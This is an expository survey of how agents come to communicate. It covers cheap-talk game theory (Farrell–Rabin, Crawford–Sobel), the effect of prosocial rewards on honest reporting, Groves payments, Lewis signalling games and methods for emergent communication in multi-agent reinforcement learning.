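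A team can also avoid the need for messages by letting the better-informed agent decide. Suppose both agents know A values the unit at 5, but only B knows whether its own value is 0 or 10, which are equally likely. If A decides without a report from B, the pair averages 5 points. A report would raise this to 7.5, but the pair would also average 7.5 if B decided instead.

### When sharing lowers welfare

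Pynadath and Tambe's guarantee no longer holds if agents misuse what they learn. In some solutions that participants proposed in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, using extra information lowered expected gross profit because the members' decisions depended on one another. For example, two agents might earn 10 points by always meeting at the station. If only A learns that meeting in the park would earn 12 today, and goes there without telling B, they earn nothing. A should either tell B or ignore the information.

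Full sharing can also lower welfare by discouraging agents from gathering new information. Hu and Duan (2025) model this problem in *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms*, where many agents choose among options such as hotels. Each option has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, which an agent learns only by trying it. In each round, an agent either tries a new option or returns to the best one it knows.

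A short-sighted agent cares only about its reward in the current round, so it explores only until it knows of an option of above-average quality. If all agents share their results, a single above-average discovery stops the whole group from exploring. With ten agents and option qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, exploration ends after the first round 99.9% of the time.

For example, suppose there are only two agents, A and B. In the first round, A finds an option worth 0.6 and B finds one worth 0.2. If they share these results immediately, both choose A's option from then on. If they don't, B tries another option in the second round and might find one worth 0.9, which both could use once they share results.

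Averaged over all possible first finds, blocking the first exchange costs each agent 0.083 points in the second round and gains it about 0.021 in every later round. It takes four later rounds to recover the loss, so blocking raises total welfare if the game has at least seven rounds. Hu and Duan give a general condition for any number of agents. If the rounds run from 0 to T, some period without communication is better than constant sharing exactly when

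T > min over Δ of [(x₁ + … + x_Δ)/y_(Δ+1) + Δ].

Here the platform blocks sharing after each of the first Δ rounds, xᵢ is the average loss in round i from acting without the others' results, and y_(Δ+1) is the average gain in each round after sharing begins. In the two-agent example, the lowest value is 5, at Δ = 1. Blocking is more likely to help when the game is long or when most options are poor, because short-sighted agents then settle for less.

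A team reward alone would not fix this problem. Trying a new option does not affect the other agents' rewards in the current round, so a short-sighted agent would stop exploring at the same point even if it counted everyone's reward. To explore longer, it would also have to count future rewards. Sharing information would not hurt a far-sighted team, because its members could keep exploring after hearing about a good option.

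In the model, far-sighted agents with selfish rewards want the others to keep exploring, so they hide their useful discoveries until the last opportunity to share, and each explores too much on its own. Hu and Duan simulated such agents using ratings of 825 hotels in Athens. Restricting them to a single exchange at a well-chosen time led them to share earlier, which raised the total reward per agent over 50 rounds by at least 12%, from 41.8 to more than 46.7.

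## When a prosocial reward makes messages believable

Agents benefit from pooling information only if the speaker tells the truth and the listener acts on it. In the original item-division example, the ball was worth 9 points to A and 10 to B. A selfish B would want A to think the ball was worth 10 to B whatever its true value, so A would learn nothing from B saying so. With a team reward, a false claim could send the ball to the wrong agent and lower B's own reward.

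### A job applicant with a reason to lie

Farrell and Rabin (1996) give a simple example in *Cheap Talk*. A company, Rayco, wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers the two equally likely. Sally wants the demanding job in either case, but Rayco wants to give it to her only if her ability is high.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
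|---|---|---|
| High | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Low | Sally 2, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

If Rayco believed her, Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it. Rayco therefore ignores the claim and always offers the undemanding job, the better choice for Rayco on average.

Now give Sally a prosocial weight of w. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 2(1 − w) to her and the undemanding one is worth (1 − w) + 3w, or 1 + 2w, so she prefers to admit it when w is above 1/4. If her ability is high, she wants the demanding job at any weight. Above a weight of 1/4, Rayco can therefore believe whatever she says, even if she gives her own points nearly three times as much weight as Rayco's.

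A speaker has a reason to tell the truth if a misinformed listener would make a choice that is bad for the speaker too. Farrell and Rabin use such examples to answer the common objection that nobody has a reason to be honest when messages don't directly affect payoffs.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

With only two ability levels, Sally is either honest or not. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied a speaker whose information can take any value on a scale, and found that a partial conflict of interest makes messages vague.

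In the standard version of their model, a sender sees a state θ, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sender then sends a message, which does not itself affect either player's loss, and the receiver chooses an action y. The receiver loses (y − θ)² and the sender loses (y − θ − b)². So the receiver wants an action equal to θ, while the sender wants one that is higher by b, a bias they both know.

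The receiver cannot rely on exact reports here. If it took every number literally, the sender would add b to the truth, and if it corrected for this by subtracting b, the sender would add 2b. But the sender may tell the truth if it can choose only between a few broad messages, because the next message up would then exaggerate more than it wants.

For example, let b be 0.1, and suppose the sender says only whether the state is below or above 0.3. The receiver chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the state is 0.29, the sender would like an action of 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports the lower range. If the state is 0.31, it prefers to report the upper range.

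The higher range has to be wider than the lower one to make exaggeration unattractive. If the boundary were at 0.5, the receiver would choose 0.25 or 0.75. A sender that saw 0.45 would prefer 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would claim that the value was in the upper half.

The maximum number of messages follows from this condition:

1. At a boundary t, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring actions, so its ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between them.
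2. If the ranges below and above t have widths L₁ and L₂, the receiver's actions are t − L₁/2 and t + L₂/2. Their midpoint is t + (L₂ − L₁)/4, so L₂ = L₁ + 4b. Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b.
3. With N ranges, the widths add up to N × L₁ + 2N(N − 1)b, where L₁ is now the width of the lowest range. This total must equal 1.
4. L₁ must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

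With a bias b of 0.05, the sender can use at most three messages, and with 0.1 at most two. Once b reaches 1/4, only babbling is possible. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this limit does not depend on how many symbols the channel can carry. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

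Vague messages hurt both the sender and the receiver. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Cheap Talk*, shows that the receiver's average loss equals its remaining uncertainty about the state, and that the sender's average loss is the same amount plus a fixed b², where b is the sender's bias. Even a very biased sender would therefore choose precise communication before seeing the state if it could commit to honesty, but once it knows the state, it has a reason to misreport it.

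### What a prosocial weight does to the bias

We can add prosocial weights to this model. The following is a derivation from Crawford and Sobel's formula, not a result that they published. If both agents put a weight of w on the other, the sender's loss is

(1 − w)(y − θ − b)² + w(y − θ)².

This is lowest at y = θ + (1 − w)b. In the same way, the receiver's ideal action becomes θ + wb. The gap between the two ideals is

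(1 − w)b − wb = (1 − 2w)b.

Apart from a constant, each loss is still the squared distance from the agent's new ideal, so the earlier formula applies with (1 − 2w)b in place of b. The table shows the results for an original bias of 0.3, which is too large for selfish agents to communicate at all. The last two columns give the sum of both agents' losses without the prosocial weights, so lower is better.

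| w | Remaining bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries between messages | Joint loss with those messages | Joint loss with babbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | none | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.223 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.09, 0.43 | 0.085 | 0.213 |
| 0.45 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.07, 0.26, 0.57 | 0.065 | 0.212 |
| 0.50 | 0 | no limit | exact report | 0.045 | 0.212 |

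The first row is babbling, since a single message carries no information. A second message becomes possible once w exceeds 1/12. At w = 0.25, the pair has closed more than half of the gap between the selfish result and the joint-welfare optimum. Precise communication needs a much higher w. Ten messages require w above 0.49, and the sender can report the exact state only when w is exactly 1/2, which is equivalent to a team reward.

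The last column separates two effects of a prosocial reward. Without informative messages, a team reward lowers the joint loss only from 0.257 to 0.212, because the receiver moves its action towards a compromise but still doesn't know the state. Most of the possible improvement comes from information that the sender now has a reason to report honestly.

The two agents can have different weights. If the sender's weight is w_S and the receiver's is w_R, the remaining bias is (1 − w_S − w_R)b. If one agent has a weight of 1/2 and the other is selfish, the remaining bias is therefore 0.15 and they can use two messages, whether the selfish agent is the sender or the receiver.

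The formula also implies that agents can be too altruistic to communicate well. If both have a weight of 0.6, the bias is −0.06, and the sender wants a lower action than the receiver does because each cares more about the other's loss than its own. They can use three messages, the same number as with a weight of 0.4. If each counted only the other's loss, they could communicate no better than two selfish agents.

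Full disclosure may need less prosociality if the state can take only a few values. In an example from Wolitzky, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the sender's bias is 3/16. When the state is 0, the sender gains by reporting 1/4, because the action is then 1/16 from its ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias of 1/8 or less, the sender can't gain by lying, because even the smallest lie would put the action at least as far above its ideal as the truth leaves it below. If both agents had a prosocial weight of 1/6 or more, the bias would be small enough for the sender to report all four values honestly.

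Published work on altruistic senders supports the general direction of this result, with some limits. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) starts with a sender whose preferences over the receiver's actions do not depend on the state, and adds a positive or negative concern for the receiver. One result is that more alignment never makes communication worse and may improve it. Another is that even slight antagonism prevents informative cheap talk, including when both sides would gain from it.

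### Exaggeration in the item-division game

In the item-division game, the sender's temptation to exaggerate grows with how much it values the item, whereas the Crawford–Sobel sender always exaggerates by the same amount. Suppose A decides who gets one unit of an item after hearing a report from B, and both have a prosocial weight of 0.4. A gives B the unit when 0.4 times its estimate of B's value is more than 0.6 times its own value, which means its own value is below two-thirds of that estimate.

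If the unit is worth 4 to B, B wants it whenever 0.6 × 4 is more than 0.4 times A's value, so whenever A's value is below 6. To get the unit in exactly those cases, B would have to convince A that the unit is worth 9 to B. In general, B wants A to believe that B's value is 2.25 times its true value. If the true value is above about 4.4, B would claim the maximum of 10.

Honest communication is therefore very limited in this game, even at a fairly high weight. If values can be any number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, B can credibly distinguish only very low ones. However many messages the agents use, a single message has to cover every value from about 1.5 to 10, or from about 2.7 to 10 at a weight of 0.45. The efficient one-bit report in the previous section divided the values at 5. In this continuous version, B honestly reports which side of 5 a value is on only if the weight is 1/2.

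### Babbling under a team reward

A team reward removes the reason to lie, but babbling is still an equilibrium, as in the earlier game with two states. Farrell and Rabin point out that every game with free messages has a babbling equilibrium.

With a team reward, Sally and Rayco would earn an average total of 3.5 points if she reported honestly and Rayco listened. If they babbled, with Sally sending noise and Rayco ignoring it, Rayco would always offer the demanding job and their average total would be 2.5. Neither could gain the extra point by changing alone, because Rayco would ignore honest reports and could learn nothing from noise.

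Farrell and Rabin nevertheless call this equilibrium "absurd" when the players share a language. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence, then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. If Sally says her ability is low and has no reason to lie, Rayco will not treat the sentence as meaningless.

Messages have no usual meanings for small agents trained from scratch. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low ability, as long as Rayco understood. A great many codes would work equally well, and untrained agents have no reason to prefer any of them. The argument against babbling is therefore much stronger for language models, which already know a human language.

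Game theorists have also looked for formal reasons to expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a 2008 result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for the uniform-quadratic model. Suppose there is a small chance that the sender simply tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver simply believes the message. If higher states lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions, then only the equilibrium with the most messages remains as these chances shrink to zero. The same can happen if lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. But the result doesn't show that learning agents will find that equilibrium.

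Learning agents may not settle at any equilibrium when their interests differ. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studied senders and receivers that used Q-learning. With no bias, they moved away from babbling and communicated a lot of information, though almost never all of it. With a positive bias, every simulation ended in a cycle. Senders that saw low states copied messages used for higher states, and senders that saw middle states then switched messages to distinguish themselves. The number of messages in the earlier table is therefore a limit on stable communication and does not predict what two learners will be doing when training stops.

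### Whether cooperation is necessary

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* concluded that cooperation appears to be necessary for language to emerge, because its prosocial agents learned to use free symbols and its selfish agents did not. It also cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that we shouldn't expect agents to communicate once their interests differ by a finite amount. This overstates their result, since agents in the uniform-quadratic model can communicate to some extent at any bias below 1/4.

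The item-division game resembles Sally's case, since a selfish agent wants every unit that it values at all. Agents that both want more may still report honestly which of two things they prefer. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and earns 1 if the buyer takes either one. The buyer would not believe a claim that both are excellent. But if the seller says only which is better, it has no reason to lie, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

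Something similar could happen in a negotiation. A needs B's agreement, so it gains from knowing whether to offer books or hats. B also benefits from a better offer, but it might hide its preference so that it can bargain for more. Farrell and Rabin cite two theoretical papers from 1989 in which cheap talk matters in bargaining. They also cite an experiment in which people who could talk achieved more gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested bargainers. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

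#### Checkable and binding messages

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* also gave selfish agents a channel for proposals. Unlike cheap talk, a proposal bound its sender if the partner accepted it. The agents learned to negotiate through this channel without a prosocial reward, so not all communication required cooperation.

Checkable messages can even lead selfish agents to reveal everything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of research to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose B can prove its value for the ball or stay silent, and wants A to think that the value is high:

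1. If the value is 10, B proves it.
2. A then knows that silence means a value of 9 or less, so a B with a value of 9 gains by proving it too.
3. Silence now means 8 or less, and the same reasoning continues down the scale.

In the end, B has a reason to speak unless its value is the lowest, so A correctly takes silence to mean the lowest value. This argument holds only if A draws these conclusions and knows that B has the proof. If B might lack proof, A can't be sure that silence means a low value.

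A sender can also make its messages credible by committing to a reporting rule before seeing the facts. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor could say anything, the judge would ignore the prosecutor's messages and acquit everyone.

But suppose the prosecutor commits to an investigation that reports "convict" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants with a "convict" report are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, which is 60% of all defendants. The report is informative, but only the prosecutor benefits, because the judge wrongly convicts 30% of all defendants and would have made the same share of errors by acquitting everyone.

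#### Repeated play

Selfish agents may also be honest to protect future cooperation. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* suggested that its agents failed to use cheap talk partly because they had no memory of earlier rounds and could not punish a partner for misleading them.

For example, suppose two selfish agents with a bias of 0.3 play the Crawford–Sobel game repeatedly and learn the true state after each round. They agree that the sender will report the state exactly and the receiver will choose the action halfway between their ideal actions. Each then loses 0.0225 per round. If either breaks the agreement, they babble from then on, with the receiver losing 0.083 per round and the sender 0.173.

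An agent that breaks the agreement reduces its own loss by at most 0.0225, and only once. In every later round, the receiver then loses an extra 0.061 and the sender an extra 0.151. Both do better by keeping the agreement if each weighs a loss in the next round at least 27% as heavily as the same loss now. In a single round with this bias, selfish agents cannot exchange any information.

The threat has a weakness, because after a breach both agents would gain by forgiving it and starting again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) looks for agreements that survive this problem. In these agreements, the receiver ends up choosing a compromise that depends on the state and always favours the receiver at least slightly. However, the paper assumes that both players can essentially see each other's full strategy after each round. In the item-division game, an agent never learns its partner's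 values, so it would struggle to tell whether the partner had lied.

#### Signalling with little common interest

In *Communication and Common Interest* (2013), the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Manolo Martínez tested the link between shared interests and communication more broadly. They used a computer to search many signalling games in which messages had no direct effect on payoffs, measured how far the sender's and receiver's preferences diverged, and checked whether each game had an equilibrium with informative signals.

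Only a few games with no common interest by their measure had an informative equilibrium, and the share of games with one rose steadily with common interest. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, found a similar pattern when they modelled how signalling evolves. Common interest strongly predicted how much information the sender passed on, again with rare exceptions.

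An example from Wolitzky's lecture, due to Lipnowski and Ravid, illustrates how a sender that doesn't care about the truth can still inform a receiver. The state is 1 or 2, with equal probability. The receiver can choose 1, choose 2 or do nothing. It gains 1/3 of a point for matching the state, loses 1 point for choosing the wrong number and gets 0 for doing nothing. The sender earns the number the receiver chooses, or 0 if the receiver does nothing, whatever the state.

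Without information, the receiver does nothing. Suppose the sender always says "2" when the state is 2, and says "2" a third of the time when the state is 1. If the receiver hears "1", it knows the state is 1 and chooses 1. If it hears "2", the state is 2 with probability 3/4, so the receiver is indifferent between choosing 2 and doing nothing, and does each half the time. The sender earns 1 on average from either message, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

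This equilibrium may be fragile because the sender is indifferent between the messages and so has no reason to use them in exactly these proportions. Wolitzky questions whether such equilibria would survive small changes to the sender's preferences. Together with the two simulation studies, the equilibrium suggests that cheap talk can carry information without cooperation, but is far more likely to do so when the agents share interests.

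#### Language models that say too much

Language models often communicate more than theory predicts for selfish agents. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, with biases from 0 to 0.12. They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure).

| Bias | Most messages in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
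|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages exclude one model that often failed to follow the required format. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, an exaggeration a listener can easily undo. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many ranges to use, some could state the ones the theory predicts, but they did not use them unprompted.

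The models may have given up nothing by being informative. The receiver in this test was a statistical model fitted to their messages, so it could subtract a constant exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a sender that revealed everything lost about 0.014 on average, while one that used the two equilibrium messages would have lost 0.050. The experiment therefore does not show how the models would behave if vague messages reduced their losses.

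Talking can also help competing agents because they usually share some interests. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models claimed shares of a limited supply. In the competitive condition, about four in five rounds without messages failed because the agents claimed more than was available. When they could talk first, their joint efficiency rose from 18.0% to 63.2%. Both agents wanted more of the supply, but each could benefit from agreeing on claims that fitted within it.

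### Paying selfish agents to tell the truth

A designer can also leave the agents selfish and change what they earn for their reports. In 1973 the economist Theodore Groves described payments that make an honest report each agent's best choice. The designer asks each agent how much it values each possible outcome, chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, and pays each agent the total value that the others reported for that outcome.

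Suppose an item is worth 8 points to A and 3 to B. If both tell the truth, A gets the item but no payment, because B gets no value from the allocation. B doesn't get the item but receives a payment of 8. The table compares this outcome with what happens if either agent lies.

| Reports | Who gets the item | A's item + payment | B's item + payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 8, B says 3 | A | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
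| A says 8, B says 9 | B | 0 + 9 = 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| A says 2, B says 3 | B | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

B would lose 5 points by claiming that the item was worth 9, and A would lose 5 by claiming that it was worth 2. In general, an agent's total is its true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values. The designer maximizes the agent's reported value plus those same reported values of the others. An agent that tells the truth therefore makes the designer maximize exactly what the agent will receive, even if the others lie.

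Each agent's earnings therefore have the same form as a team reward, but with the others' reports in place of their true gains. The reports are also no longer cheap talk, because the designer has fixed in advance what each number means and must act on it. The agents cannot get stuck in an equilibrium where the listener ignores the reports.

In this form, the designer pays 8 points to allocate an item worth 8. To reduce this cost, it can charge each agent the highest total value the others could have had if that agent were absent. The charge does not depend on the agent's own report, so reporting honestly is still its best choice. Without A, B would have had the item, so A pays 3 and keeps a net gain of 5. Without B, A would still have had the item, so B's payment of 8 and charge of 8 cancel out. A therefore pays the second-highest reported value for the item, as in a second-price auction.

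A's net gain of 5 is the total with A (8) minus the total without A (3), so it is a kind of difference reward, with the agent's absence as the default. Garrido-Merchán similarly connects these payments, known as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves transfers, to the counterfactual baselines used to assign credit to learning agents.

The payments have practical drawbacks. The 3 points that A pays cannot go to B, because B could raise its income by reporting 7 instead of 3. If those 3 points leave the pair, the two agents keep only 5 of the 8 points. The agents can also collude. In the version without charges, A could report 100 at no cost to itself, and B would receive 100.

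Learning to be honest may also be slow. In this draw, A earns the same from any report above 3, so it gets no feedback on whether 8 was better than 5. It would learn the difference only from draws in which B's value fell between 5 and 8.

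## How agents learn a shared code

A team reward makes honest messages worthwhile only once the messages mean something, and agents trained from scratch start with symbols that have no meaning. The speaker has to learn what to send while the listener learns how to respond, and each can learn only from what the other already does.

### Two states and two signals

The smallest version of the problem is the earlier game with two equally likely states, in which both agents earn 1 if the listener's action matches the state that the speaker saw, and nothing otherwise. The speaker sends signal 1 or signal 2, and the listener takes action 1 or action 2. Four probabilities describe their policies:

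- The speaker sends signal 1 with probability p in state 1 and q in state 2.
- The listener takes action 1 with probability x after signal 1 and y after signal 2.

In state 1, the pair succeeds if the listener takes action 1, which has a probability of px + (1 − p)y. In state 2, it needs action 2, which has a probability of q(1 − x) + (1 − q)(1 − y). Each state occurs half the time, so the chance of success is

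½[px + (1 − p)y + q(1 − x) + (1 − q)(1 − y)] = ½[1 + (p − q)(x − y)].

The first bracket, p − q, measures how much the signal depends on the state, and the second, x − y, measures how much the action depends on the signal. The pair always succeeds if both brackets equal 1 or both equal −1. These two cases are the two possible full codes. If either bracket is zero, the pair succeeds half the time whatever the other agent does.

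The formula also gives each agent's gradient, the rate at which success changes as the agent adjusts its policy. The speaker's gradient with respect to p is ½(x − y), which is zero if the listener ignores the signals, because x then equals y. The listener's gradient is ½(p − q), which is zero if the speaker's signals do not depend on the state. At the babbling equilibrium both gradients are zero, so neither agent learns from the other.

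Agents that can follow their gradients exactly need only a tiny amount of accidental agreement to escape from it. Suppose p and x start at 0.51 and q and y at 0.49, and each agent repeatedly changes its probabilities by a tenth of the gradient. Both brackets then grow by 10% per update.

| Updates | p − q and x − y | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50.1% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 50.9% |
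| 30 | 0.35 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 0.91 | 91.0% |

When the agents are halfway to a working code, their reward has risen by less than one percentage point. Real learners don't know their gradients and have to estimate them from wins and losses. At the start, the speaker's choice of signal changes its chance of winning by only 0.02. The speaker would need to try each signal about 5,000 times in the same state before that difference was twice its standard error, and the listener would keep changing during those trials.

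### Learning from wins and losses

The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969 to explain how signals could gain meaning by convention. Later researchers asked whether simple learners would find a code. In the standard model, the speaker has an urn for each state that starts with one ball for each signal, and the listener has an urn for each signal that starts with one ball for each action. Each agent draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and sends the signal or takes the action marked on it. After a success, each agent returns its ball and adds another of the same kind.

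All four probabilities start at 1/2, so the gradients are zero. But if the state in the first round is 1 and, by chance, the speaker sends signal 1 and the listener takes action 1, each agent adds a ball. This raises p and x to 2/3, which moves both agents towards the same code and raises the success rate to 51.4%.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that these learners approach a full code with probability 1, and that the two codes are equally likely. The learners can take a long time, though. Barrett ran the game 1,000 times in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006), and three pairs were still succeeding less than 80% of the time after a million rounds. All three later approached a full code.

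### Partial codes

With three or more states, agents with identical interests can settle permanently on a partial code. For example, a speaker might send signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and switch between signals 2 and 3 in state 3. The listener takes action 3 after signals 2 and 3, and chooses between actions 1 and 2 after signal 1. The pair succeeds two-thirds of the time.

It could do better by reserving signal 3 for state 2. But if the speaker tries this alone, the listener takes action 3 and the pair fails, whereas signal 1 would sometimes have succeeded. The listener has no reason to reinterpret signal 3 either, because so far it has always meant state 3.

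Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners could end at a partial code or were only passing through it very slowly. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected reward rises on average throughout learning, but that the agents still have a positive probability of ending at a partial code rather than a full one.

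They also described which codes can last. If we draw a line between each state and every signal the speaker keeps using for it, the lines connect the states and signals into separate groups. In a lasting code, each group has only one state or only one signal. When n states are equally likely, each group adds 1/n to the success rate, so a code with g groups succeeds g/n of the time. The three-state example has two groups, so it succeeds 2/3 of the time.

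A four-state game could in theory end with a success rate of 1/2, if one signal stood for three of the states and the other three signals all stood for the fourth. Barrett never saw this in 1,000 runs with four signals. Every run that failed to develop a full code approached a success rate of 3/4.

Evolution leads to similar results. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, modelled large populations of speakers and listeners in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population reached a full code. With three, about 4.7% ended at a partial code. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, and Christina Pawlowitsch, in a 2008 paper, proved by different methods that populations can end at a partial code whenever there are more than two equally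 likely states.

The trap lasts only while the speaker keeps using the spare signal. If the speaker stopped sending signal 3 altogether, agents that gave it a new meaning would lose nothing with existing partners and would do better with each other. Huttegger and colleagues also found that a little random mutation can make a full code much more likely.

### What makes a full code more likely

Barrett changed the urn game in several ways. The table shows how often pairs failed to develop a full code after a million rounds. The first three rows, and the two in which agents remove balls, are based on 1,000 runs each. The others are based on 100 or 200.

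| Game | Runs that missed a full code |
|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 signals | 9.6% |
| 4 states, 4 signals | 21.9% |
| 8 states, 8 signals | 59.4% |
| 3 states, 4 signals | 1.5% |
| 3 states, 5 signals | 0% |
| 4 states, 4 signals, remove one ball after a failure | 0.8% |
| 4 states, 4 signals, remove two balls after a failure | 24.0% |
| 3 states with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | 31% |
| 3 states with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 88% |
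| 3 states with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 100% |

Extra signals help because any of them can come to represent a state that would otherwise share a signal with another state. Removing balls after a failure lets agents forget bad habits, but removing too many makes them lose good ones as well. With eight states, even removing one ball for each one added was too much, and 81.5% of runs failed to reach a full code. Longer training helped little, and in the four-state game 19 of 100 runs were still failing after 100 million rounds.

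Unequal state probabilities make learning harder because the listener can do well while ignoring the signals. If there are only two states and state 1 occurs 80% of the time, a listener that always takes action 1 succeeds 80% of the time. It should switch to action 2 after signal 2 only if the speaker is more than four times as likely to send that signal in state 2 as in state 1. A speaker that has barely begun to distinguish the states falls far short of that ratio. Once the listener has settled on action 1, nothing the speaker does affects the reward. Argiento and colleagues report that, in simulations, urn learners sometimes end up in this position even with two states.

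Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) generalize the argument in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. A listener that has one clearly best policy without messages should ignore any speaker whose messages are close to random. Many training methods also reward agents for acting unpredictably to keep them exploring, which pushes the speaker back towards random messages.

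The item-division game often puts agents in the same position. If A values a unit at 8, it should keep the unit unless a message raises its estimate of B's value from 5 to more than 8, so a weak hint doesn't change its decision. The agents lose so little by not communicating in this game that A has little reason to start listening.

Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025) gives the speaker an urn for each signal instead of one for each state. The speaker draws a ball from each urn in a fixed order and sends the first signal whose ball matches the state. The listener chooses its action in the same way. Once signal 1 stands for one state, its urn contains mostly balls for that state, so the speaker rarely uses it for any other.

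Shearer proved that these agents reach a full code with probability 1 whenever the numbers of states and signals are equal, no matter how unequal the states' probabilities are. In a test with five states, the rarest of which occurred about 1.3% of the time, 99.1% of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9% after ten million rounds. The rule loses some reward early on, because a speaker that finds no match stays silent and the pair earns nothing in that round.

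Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied the gradient methods researchers use for neural networks and found that learners usually converge to strict equilibria, in which an agent that changes its policy alone does strictly worse. A full code is a strict equilibrium, but babbling and the partial code above are not. They also proved, for two standard methods, that agents converge to a strict equilibrium in which every state has its own signal if they start close enough to it. This helps explain why a code lasts once agents have nearly learned it, but agents that start with random signals must first get close to such an equilibrium.

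### When talking has a cost

Even a small deduction from reward for talking or listening can end communication before a code forms. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues let the speaker decide whether to talk and the listener whether to listen, with a deduction for each who did. Both gained 1 for a correct guess and lost 1 for a wrong one. When both took part, each had an expected reward of (p − q)(x − y) before the deductions.

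At the start of the experiments, the four probabilities lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so this product was at most 0.04. The listener was attentive 75% of the time, so talking was worth at most 0.03 to the speaker. Any penalty for talking above 0.03 gave the speaker a reason to talk less, even though a full code would have been worth 1. A team reward would also count the listener's gain, but this would raise the limit only to 0.06.

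Pairs of ordinary learners succeeded less often as the cost rose. They did much better if an agent could observe its partner's rewards and work out which actions those rewards favored. But when both agents assumed the other would adapt to them and planned accordingly, they agreed only about half the time, presumably because each picked a code and waited for the other to follow.

Lőrincz and colleagues also tried learners that estimate the value of each action. These learners did worst with separate rewards, but slowly reached agreement when each could use the other's reward. A partner that has stopped learning also helps. If the speaker always uses the same code, p − q stays at 1 or −1, so the listener has a strong gradient from the first round.

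### Passing gradients through the channel

In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the speaker sends a number instead of a discrete symbol. The listener's network calculates how its error would change if the number were slightly higher or lower, and passes this back to the speaker's network. Noise in the channel encourages the speaker to send clearly separated numbers, which it can round to discrete symbols after training.

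In the two-signal game, the speaker could use this method to learn directly that signal 1 is 0.02 better than signal 2 in state 1. Without it, the speaker needs thousands of wins and losses to detect the difference. The method can't help if the listener's response doesn't change at all with the message, because the speaker then receives no gradient. It works because an untrained network usually responds at least slightly to its inputs.

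Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that this approach improves performance, but object that it treats the agents as parts of a single system. The speaker has to learn from calculations inside the listener's network, which an independent learner has no access to. The approach also assumes that the listener will pass back accurate information, so it is better suited to agents trained together by one designer than to agents with different owners.

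### Biases for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues kept the agents separate and added a term to each one's training objective. The speaker's term, the speaking bias, encourages it to use all its symbols about equally often overall but to be fairly predictable in any given situation. Together, these aims make the message depend on what the speaker has seen. In the two-signal game, any small difference between p and q then grows even if the listener ignores both signals. If the difference reached 0.8, a listener that learned to respond would succeed 90% of the time, so it would have a much stronger reason to listen.

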